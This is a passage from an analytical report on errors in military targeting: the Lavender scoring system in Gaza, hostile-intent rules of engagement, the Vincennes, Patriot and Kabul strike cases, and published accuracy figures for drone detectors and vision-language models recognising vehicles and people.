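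The content of a message can mislead as well. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, according to a Jerusalem Post account of a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. An internal Israeli audit found that the software processing intercepted calls could not tell this code from ordinary talk about fruit.

Facial recognition can connect a person to these records. However, the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* observes that such systems can establish who someone is but not their legal status, such as whether they are a civilian or hors de combat. Whistleblowers said that systems at Israeli checkpoints in Gaza had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to arrests and interrogations. Soldiers can release a person they have arrested by mistake, but they cannot reverse a lethal strike.

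### Combining conditions

A designer can combine several indicators in one target profile. If AND joins them, the profile matches only people who show every indicator, so adding another can never enlarge the group. With OR, one indicator is enough, so adding another can never shrink the group. The table assumes that the sensors and software read every indicator correctly.

| Target profile | Protected people it matches | Lawful targets it misses |
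|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Armed farmers, guards and police; medics carrying collected rifles | Unarmed soldiers; lookouts |
| Rifle AND enemy uniform | Medics carrying collected rifles | Unarmed soldiers; lookouts; all fighters in civilian clothes |
| Rifle OR enemy uniform | Armed farmers, guards and police; all medics and chaplains in uniform | Unarmed fighters and lookouts in civilian clothes |
| Rifle AND inside an evacuated area | Armed residents who stayed or came back | Unarmed soldiers; lookouts; all fighters outside the area |

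The drone in Wood's headquarters example evidently follows an OR rule, since it attacks people in combat dress as well as people who seem to be armed. Requiring both conditions would spare nearly all the cleaners and secretaries. It would also spare unarmed officers at their desks, who may be the reason for the attack.

Requiring several signs together reduces mistakes most when the signs go wrong for different reasons. A farmer with a rifle is unlikely to be wearing an enemy uniform too, so requiring both signs would probably exclude him. But a police officer in a city run by an armed group may, because of his job, share a chat group with its fighters, call them often and appear in photographs with them. An analyst could easily mistake these three links for independent confirmation, though they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

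Many systems add up a score, which produces a rule between AND and OR. Suppose that software looks for four signs and awards 25 points for each. A threshold of 100 requires all four, like AND. A threshold of 50 requires any two, and a threshold of 25 requires any one, like OR. Real systems use many more signs and weight them unequally, but lowering the threshold still moves the profile towards OR.

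### Lavender

The best-known example of scoring people in this way is Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system used in Gaza. Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender marks people, whereas another system, Habsora (also called the Gospel), marks buildings. Lavender recommended targets, officers authorised the strikes, and the air force carried them out.

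According to Abraham's sources, the system became central because the army changed whom it wanted to attack. In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after intelligence staff had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to make every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing, regardless of rank. The list of targets grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands. A senior officer, identified only as B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members before the war.

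Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to learn their characteristics. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address and phone number could raise a person's score. Innocent people also show some of these characteristics in wartime. One of Abraham's sources said Palestinians change phones all the time during war because they lose them or give them to relatives.

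A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained on such examples learns to treat the communications of civilian officials as signs that someone is a militant. Learning more accurately from the examples would not remove this error, because it comes from the people who labelled them.

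The widely quoted figure of 37,000 marked people was a peak. B. told Abraham that the number changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army used a broader definition, the system marked civil defence staff and police officers. B. said that on days when few people scored high enough, officers under pressure to supply more targets attacked at a lower threshold. Some people may therefore have become targets from one day to the next although nothing about them had changed.

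### The 10 per cent error and the 20-second check

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged Lavender 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use. The Lieber Institute analysis infers that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

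The 90 per cent figure is an estimate of precision, the share of the people marked who belonged to the category. The category itself is unclear, because Abraham first reports the figure as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas but later describes the other 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, they could have counted a Hamas-employed clerk with no combat role as a correct result. A sample taken at one threshold also gives little evidence about the people added after officers lowered it, and it does not show how many fighters the system missed.

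The sources said Lavender had wrongly flagged people because their communication patterns resembled a militant's, including police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, residents who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a device that had once belonged to an operative. B. said most of the mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. In those cases Lavender might have identified the militant correctly, but the army bombed whoever now had his phone.

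For supposed junior militants, the sources described a single human check before a strike: making sure the target was male. The army reasoned that the military wings had no women, so a woman on the list must be a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just listening to a voice, and checked dozens a day. The check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone.

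Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. Air crews often struck at night and used unguided bombs against junior targets. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. On several occasions the target was not in the house. Each strike thus relied on contacts to indicate membership, a phone to stand for a person, and an alert to indicate that the person was home.

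The pace of the campaign makes brief checks plausible. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is over 400 a day, although the total includes targets of every kind, not only people Lavender marked. Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, a human signature on each strike gives very little information about who is being killed.

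### The Israeli military's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military rejects most of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

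The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to Abraham, who obtained footage of the lecture, the officer described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the army had first used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The Washington Post's sources also described Lavender as a scoring program developed in 2020. Together, these accounts are fairly strong evidence that the army scored people.

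The account of the 20-second reviews is less certain because it rests on officers whom outsiders cannot question. The military's statement does not entirely contradict the officers' testimony, since it mostly describes what the directives require, while the officers describe what they did. An intelligence official told the Washington Post, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, a requirement that a 20-second approval would satisfy. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection, but it finds that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy.

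Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In the September 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the law of war. The same month, Abraham and Rachel Szor released the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, four times as many as the original article. Kampmark's *The language of extermination* (2026) records that the military accused the filmmakers of giving a "distorted, misleading and disingenuous picture" of how it plans strikes.

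Another Israeli list gives some idea of what a better test of Lavender would involve. In 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian obtained figures from a military intelligence database that listed 47,653 people in Gaza as active members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sources said the army had compiled the names from documents captured from the groups, which the journalists could not verify. By May 2025, the database recorded about 8,900 of these people as certainly or probably dead, when Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. The journalists calculated that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. They acknowledged that the database omits fighters the army had killed but could not name, and that the ministry's total is probably too low.

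The army confirmed that the database exists. Its first reply did not dispute the figures, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why. Even if the calculation is right, it does not give Lavender's error rate, because the dead include families and neighbours killed alongside a correctly identified target, as well as people killed in attacks that did not involve Lavender. A direct test would compare the people Lavender marked with the names in the database, and only the army has both lists.

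## Permission based on hostile intent

Lavender gave the Israeli army a list of supposed members of armed groups. A soldier at a checkpoint or a ship's crew in peacetime usually has no such list. Their rules of engagement let them use force in response to what someone does or seems about to do.

The US Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, set out this kind of permission in unusual detail. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy after a freedom-of-information request. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, still explained the 2005 rules.

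### Hostile act, hostile intent and imminence

Under the Standing Rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, meant to stop US forces from carrying out their mission. A unit commander has a right and an obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or hostile intent.

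The instruction does not define "imminent" by a time or a distance. Commanders at any level judge imminence from all the facts and circumstances known to them, and "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Under that wording, a unit could fire at someone it expects will attack later in the day. An engineer programming the rule would have to invent a cut-off, such as a number of seconds to impact.

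When time and circumstances allow, US forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. They may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues. The response may be more intense than the threat, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is required.

### Self-defence and membership

The same rules also permit attacks based on membership. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, US troops may attack it without first observing a hostile act or hostile intent. They must identify the target as part of that force, but they don't have to predict what it will do, as they would in self-defence. If the United States has not declared Iran's air force hostile, for example, correctly recognising an Iranian fighter does not by itself justify shooting it down, because it may be on a training flight.

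In an armed conflict, the law of war permits attacks on combatants because they belong to the enemy's forces. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* finds no basis for individual self-defence in the customary law of armed conflict. The paper still allows for self-defence against violence unconnected to the war, such as a criminal attack on a soldier in occupied territory. Outside armed conflict, there is no general permission to kill members of another state's forces, so soldiers facing a threat rely mainly on self-defence.

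American practice mixes the two. The Standing Rules apply in war as well as peace, and US troops in Afghanistan often fired because they perceived hostile intent. But a soldier's belief that a civilian is a threat does not mean the civilian is taking part in hostilities. Gaston (2017) describes foreign forces in Afghanistan killing civilians who came too close to convoys or checkpoints, ran away when troops approached, or tended crops and irrigation ditches. The soldiers took these actions as signs of an imminent attack.

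### Inferring intent from behaviour

Nobody can observe an intention directly, so soldiers infer it from course, speed, silence, aim or approach. The same behavior often has an innocent explanation.

| What the observer sees | Hostile explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft flies towards a ship | It is beginning an attack | The ship lies under its normal route |
| An aircraft loses height and gains speed | It is diving at a target | It is descending to land |
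| A pilot does not answer the radio | The pilot is hiding | The pilot is listening to another frequency |
| A car speeds towards a checkpoint | The driver has a bomb | The driver has not noticed the checkpoint |
| A man runs from a patrol | He is a fighter escaping | He is afraid of the soldiers |
| A man digs beside a road | He is burying a bomb | He is clearing an irrigation ditch |
| A man points a rifle towards a patrol | He is about to fire | He is guarding his house and has not recognised the patrol |

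Outside information might decide between the explanations, such as a flight plan or knowledge that farmers are working along the road.

The Department of Defense withheld most of its lists of hostile-intent indicators, but it warns in the public text that no list will define hostile intent in all cases. The appendix on space operations describes its listed signs as examples, not a "checklist". Before firing at an aircraft in self-defence, commanders should consider whether it is civilian, lost, in distress, hijacked or flown by a defector. When feasible, they should send a fighter to look at an unidentified aircraft, and the fighter's pilot should take care not to startle the other aircraft's crew.

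Warnings, questions and inspections produce evidence that was not in the original sensor reading. For example, a driver's braking after a warning is evidence of his intent that earlier video of the car could not provide. A weapon that cannot take these steps has to operate without such evidence.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war, and its rules of engagement stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Intelligence officers had warned of a possible Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both Iran's air force and civilian airlines.

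The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar with computers for tracking targets. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting an identification code in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. An operator's console also registered a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but only once. That code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the console's range setting on the airfield and the setting did not follow a moving target automatically.

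The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the airline schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and Flight 655 was late. The ship's radio challenges went unanswered.

As the aircraft came within about 15 miles, the crew member who relayed tactical information began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence repeated the report without checking the console in front of him. Captain Will Rogers had already held his fire once, at 20 miles, because he lacked electronic evidence to support the identification. He now had less than a minute to decide, and he ordered the launch.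 The airliner was above 13,000 feet and about nine miles away.

The investigation found that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The crew made the main errors by attaching the wrong code to the aircraft and misreporting its altitude. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is convinced of a story rejects data that contradict it. The equipment made these errors easier to make, since operators had to move the range setting by hand and the large display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changes to the displays.

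The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire. He pointed out that the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying towards a ship in combat and had not answered warnings, and that it could still have attacked from its true altitude. Those facts were all correct, so if Crowe was right, a machine that read every instrument perfectly but followed the same reasoning might also have fired.

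Part of the problem was that the ship's crew put the burden of proof on the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quoted Crowe as saying that Rogers never received "the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft was not joining the battle. Regional orders had required ships to label all tracks originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist had them corrected. Under that default, the people on board an airliner had to show that it was harmless, although they may not have known that the Americans suspected it.

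### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the pilot began his descent, the flight path matched Patriot's profile for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators' screen therefore showed a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. They received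 no reply and, with about a minute to decide, fired.

Patriot's radar correctly detected an object, but its software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The inquiry traced that mistake to the people who set the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

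The operators also made a mistake by accepting the label, although the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules of engagement. The inquiry concluded that those rules were not robust enough. It also found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

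After this accident, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before any shot. The safeguard failed less than two weeks later. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

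The machine produced the false track, but a human made the mistake of giving the order, which was more likely because the design had made getting ready to fire and firing the same step. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot for decades, thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias. In 1992, he had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. His criticism of the organisation is persuasive, since the Army had put officers in charge of an automatic weapon without properly preparing them to supervise it.

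According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), exercises had already shown too few positive identifications of aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in training. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

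### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, including up to seven children, in a Kabul courtyard. Three days earlier, an attack by ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the city's airport. U.S. Central Command (2021) said that US forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, and that a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly in them.

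As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The drones followed the car for eight hours. Their cameras showed men collecting a bag, visiting a building that turned out to house an aid organisation, and loading the boot with items that the strike team took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport. The team believed it had "reasonable certainty" of an imminent threat, and two minutes later it fired a missile under self-defence rules.

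The team then took the large fireball as a sign that the car had carried explosives. Central Command later judged that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused it. General Kenneth McKenzie, its commander, said the car and the people killed were unlikely to have been connected with ISIS-K.

The drones had recorded real movements, and people made the decisive errors. CBS News reported that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Said told reporters, in remarks quoted by Janes, that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself. People had probably erred in linking it to a particular house and car. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), his review also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. He wanted teams to ask "what else could it be?" when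 they viewed such footage.

McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, but also said his forces had lacked the time to learn the target's pattern of life. Both can be true, because a team can follow a car for eight hours without learning who its driver is or what his ordinary working day looks like. The team had about seventy times as long as the crew of Vincennes, and much of what it saw in those eight hours strengthened the wrong conclusion. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union said in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* that personnel "saw what they wanted to see".

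JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan* (2023) reports that an earlier military investigation had found errors but no criminal negligence. Said cautioned against drawing wider lessons from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the strike still raises basic questions about how the United States chooses drone targets. The evacuation was exceptional, but Gaston's account of Afghan farmers shows that it was not unusual to mistake ordinary work for preparation for an attack.

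### What intent-recognition software predicts

Engineers often use "intent" to mean something narrower than the Standing Rules do. In research on self-driving cars, software commonly predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road within the next few seconds. Researchers score the prediction against what the pedestrian did in the rest of the recording, or against the opinions of people who watched the clip. In research on air defence, software may assign an aircraft a label such as attack, reconnaissance or retreat, based on its speed, height, heading and radar use. Recordings of real attacks are scarce and often secret, so researchers commonly use simulated flights labelled by the scenario's designer or by military specialists.

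A high score therefore means different things depending on the ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct. If Vincennes had carried software trained to predict movement, the software could have forecast Flight 655's path towards the ship almost perfectly without showing whether the pilot meant to attack. Software trained on specialists' opinions might have learned to reproduce the judgement of officers like those on the ship, who believed they were facing an F-14. In a simulator, the labels are certain only because somebody wrote each pilot's intention into the script. Software trained on those labels would have recognised a late airliner flying through a gun battle only if the scenarios had prepared it for something similar.

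Real encounters do not easily provide better labels of hostile intent. When a ship destroys an approaching aircraft, nobody can observe whether the aircraft would have attacked. If an aircraft turns away after a warning, the pilot may have abandoned an attack or may never have planned one. An accurate record would leave many of these encounters unlabelled, yet they are the cases in which a commander most needs help.

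Movement prediction can show that a missile will miss a ship, or that soldiers will have time to warn a driver before the car reaches a checkpoint. A commander can also use it to work out how long there is to find out more. But the commander would need separate evidence about who is on board and why they are travelling that way before treating the predicted path as proof of hostile intent.

### Whether unmanned systems can wait longer

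Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that machines could be more restrained than soldiers because they do not need to protect themselves when they are unsure of a target. A soldier who waits for proof may die, whereas an unmanned vehicle lost that way can be replaced.

The Tornado case gives the argument some support. A few more seconds would probably have changed the classification, and an unmanned battery defending only itself could have waited at the risk of losing a radar. The Standing Rules already provide for restraint in space, where most equipment has no crew. US forces defending satellites should prefer local, temporary and reversible effects, and a commander may protect a satellite by moving it or switching it off. These rules are also meant to limit debris and escalation, so concern for the people on the other side is not their only basis.

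The argument is weaker when the machine protects people. Patriot's main task in Iraq was to defend troops against ballistic missiles, and losing a radar could have left them exposed to the next attack. In Kabul, the Reapers had no crews on board and faced no danger from the Corolla. The team fired because it believed the car threatened people at the airport, which was a more important reason to hurry than protecting a crew would have been.

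Waiting also has to produce evidence that can change the decision. The Tornado's path was about to change in a way that Patriot's software could detect, but hours of watching the Corolla mostly gave the team more behaviour to misinterpret. A commander who orders an unmanned system to hold fire should therefore specify what it is waiting for, such as a reply to a warning or a closer look by another aircraft.

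The public definitions in the Standing Rules cover threats to designated property as well as to people, and they do not require unmanned equipment to take a first hit before responding. Anyone who wants it to wait must write that restriction into the orders and the software, and accept losing expensive equipment when a threat turns out to be real.

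## How often recognition systems get people and objects wrong

The crew of the Vincennes and the drone team in Kabul had accurate sensor data and drew the wrong conclusions from it. Image recognition software can also misread the image itself, by missing a person or mistaking a broom for a rifle. Researchers measure these errors by running the software on images whose contents they already know. Most published measurements come from universities and from work on search and rescue, because armed forces generally keep their weapons' test results secret.

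### From a picture to a labelled box

An object detector receives a digital picture as a grid of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. To train it, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of pictures and label each box, for example "tank" or "person". A training program then adjusts the calculations automatically until the detector's boxes and labels come close to the human ones. Given a new picture, the detector produces many boxes, each with a label and a score. It discards boxes that score below a set threshold and boxes that largely duplicate a higher-scoring one.

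A detector's score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the label has a 90 per cent chance of being right. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors on aerial search-and-rescue pictures and chose the threshold at which each performed best in clear conditions. On the same set of pictures, the best threshold was 0.99 for one detector and 0.45 for another, so a score of 0.9 would be too low for the first but well above the threshold for the second.

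A vision-language model, which learns from pictures and text, can name objects it was not specifically trained to recognise. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, found that such models were poor at locating objects in a scene. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army's research laboratory, therefore used an ordinary detector to draw boxes around possible vehicles and the model to identify what was in each box.

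### What the test scores measure

Testers compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people drew on the same pictures. A detector's box commonly counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

Suppose the test pictures contain 100 tanks. The detector labels 90 boxes "tank", and 80 of those labels are right. Its recall, the share of the tanks it found, is 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of its "tank" labels that are right, is 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent.

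Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. To summarise this trade-off, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. *Attention from Above* (2026), a paper on locating objects from drones, calls this area for one class of object the average precision, and calls the average over all classes the mean average precision. A perfect detector would score 1, or 100 on a percentage scale.

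Scores for individual classes can differ greatly from the mean. In *UAVD-Mamba* (2025), a standard detector reached a mean of 75 on drone pictures of civilian vehicles, but scored 96 for cars, 95 for buses, 56 for vans and 54 for freight vehicles. A commander worried about hitting delivery vans would want the separate figures. The mean also covers every possible threshold, whereas a weapon operates at one.

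*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) points out that detectors with similar average scores can differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. The paper tested detectors that accept a written description of what to look for. In forest pictures with nobody in them, a detector called GLIP drew about 21 false "person" boxes per picture at a threshold of 0.25, and every picture had at least one. Another detector, which the researchers had adapted to the task, produced very few.

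### Military vehicles

In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) used 1,700 drone images with seven labels: artillery, missile, radar, rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. They altered the images to simulate different viewing conditions and trained a small, fast detector on each version. Mean average precision ranged from 0.60 in greyscale to 0.70 in simulated night vision. In the version with light fog, blur and contrast changes, the detector missed about 44 per cent of the objects, and about 38 per cent of its detections were wrong.

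Those results are weak evidence of how well recognition works with real night or thermal cameras. The researchers imitated night vision by brightening ordinary photographs and tinting them green. Their "thermal" pictures were greyscale photographs in false colours, which contain no information about heat. The modest scores therefore come from pictures that kept most of their visible detail.

Distance has a larger effect. Ranasinghe and colleagues tested vision-language models on a military dataset of 2,595 images of eight vehicle types, taken from one to five kilometres away. The table shows the results for the three strongest models and how much they varied across different ways of asking the question.

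| Model | 1 km | 2 km | 3 to 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67–74% correct | 67–73% | 34–36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67–74% | 64–70% | 31–33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64–73% | 62–66% | 28–31% |

Some of the figures for one and two kilometres may be too high. When a model could answer in its own words, the researchers counted the keyword it used most often for each vehicle type as the correct answer for that type, so a model that consistently used a wrong name might still have received credit. But accuracy also fell by about half in tests where the models answered from a fixed list.

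These models date from 2024, and far more capable ones now exist. The newer models probably do better on the closer pictures, but they may gain less at long range, where a vehicle covers fewer pixels and the camera has not recorded the details that separate one type from another.

The same researchers added simulated rain to computer-generated desert scenes. GPT-4o's score fell by at most three percentage points, and rose slightly with one way of prompting it. But in one badly degraded picture, the best model identified a tank as a boat. Its explanation, that the object had a curved hull and was surrounded by water, would have seemed sensible to an operator who read only that.

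A high score on MSTAR, a long-established benchmark for radar images, can be misleading. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists the serial number of each vehicle in its test set-up. A single T-72 tank supplies both 299 training images, taken at an angle of 17 degrees, and 274 test images, taken at 15 degrees. Doing well on these images shows that software can recognise the same tank from almost the same angle. A different T-72, with other equipment bolted on or a net over the turret, would be a harder test.

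### People seen from the air

Most published research on detecting people from drones concerns lost hikers and disaster victims. The detectors resemble those a weapon might use, although rescuers and attackers look for different people. According to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), public datasets cover camera heights from less than 10 metres to more than 120.

In clear daylight, the three detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested found 75 to 79 per cent of the people in high-altitude photographs of wilderness. They found 88 to 89 per cent in lower-altitude video of actors playing lost or injured people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani then simulated bad conditions without changing the thresholds, since an operator would normally fix a threshold before a flight. The next table shows the results for the lower-altitude video at the most severe level of each condition.

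| Condition | People found, range across three detectors |
|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 88–89% |
| Rain | 78–86% |
| Sun glare on water | 63–67% |
| Motion blur | 33–48% |
| Smoke | 30–39% |
| Dust | 5–16% |
| Low light | 0% |

Glare also created false alarms, raising one detector's wrong boxes from 33 to 655 and cutting its precision from 97 to 51 per cent. The good result for rain does not carry over to other cameras. In the larger wilderness photographs, the detectors found at most 6 per cent of people in rain. This may be because the simulation scaled the rain streaks to the size of the picture, while the people covered about as many pixels as in the smaller pictures. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not tested this explanation.

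The low-light level corresponds to dim dusk. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran one detector on 300 real night photographs taken by drones, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The photographs showed lit city streets, unlike anything in the detector's training pictures, so darkness may explain only part of the failure. Retraining with darkened pictures raised recall at the darkest simulated level from zero to between 6 and 19 per cent. On the real night photographs, the retrained detector found 4 people instead of 2.

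A detector that cannot see people in the dark gives the same output for a field full of people as for an empty one, so users get no warning that it has failed. Someone awaiting rescue may die because no help comes, and a commander planning an attack might conclude from the same output that no civilians are near a target. Missing a civilian beside a tank is a false negative for the detector, but it makes a harmful attack more likely.

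Movement and clothing also affect detection. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) tested detectors on drone video of a site absent from their training data. It counted a success if the person was among the 16 highest-scoring places in the picture, which is a lenient standard. From 117 metres up, a standard detector succeeded in up to 92 per cent of samples showing a person in red walking on bright gravel. On another day, a person in earth-coloured clothes kept still, lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half hidden under branches. From 60 metres and higher, the success rate was between zero and 7.5 per cent. When this person put on a bright vest, the rate rose to as much as 100 per cent at 90 metres and 95 per cent at 60 metres.

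The trial involved one site and only one or two people, and height, pose and cover changed together, so it cannot show which mattered most. But it suggests that a detector may readily detect a civilian walking in bright clothes and miss a wounded soldier lying still in camouflage. The best setting also depended on height, and the one that worked best at 117 metres found the walker in only 3.8 per cent of samples at 9 metres.

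### Carried weapons and look-alike objects

Published results are better for guns in surveillance video. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reached 94.3 per cent precision and 90.2 per cent recall on 2,191 pictures not used in its training. Its training data included pictures without weapons, which helps to limit false alarms. But only 444 of the test pictures, about one in five, contained no weapon. Cameras in most places record far more unarmed people than armed ones, so precision would be lower there even if the detector worked just as well.

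The basic detector in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), trained on 400 pictures, scored a mean average precision of 0.41, and 0.15 for small objects. The low scores are unsurprising with so little training data. The detector also mistook a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer for firearms, and phones are among the most common things people hold.

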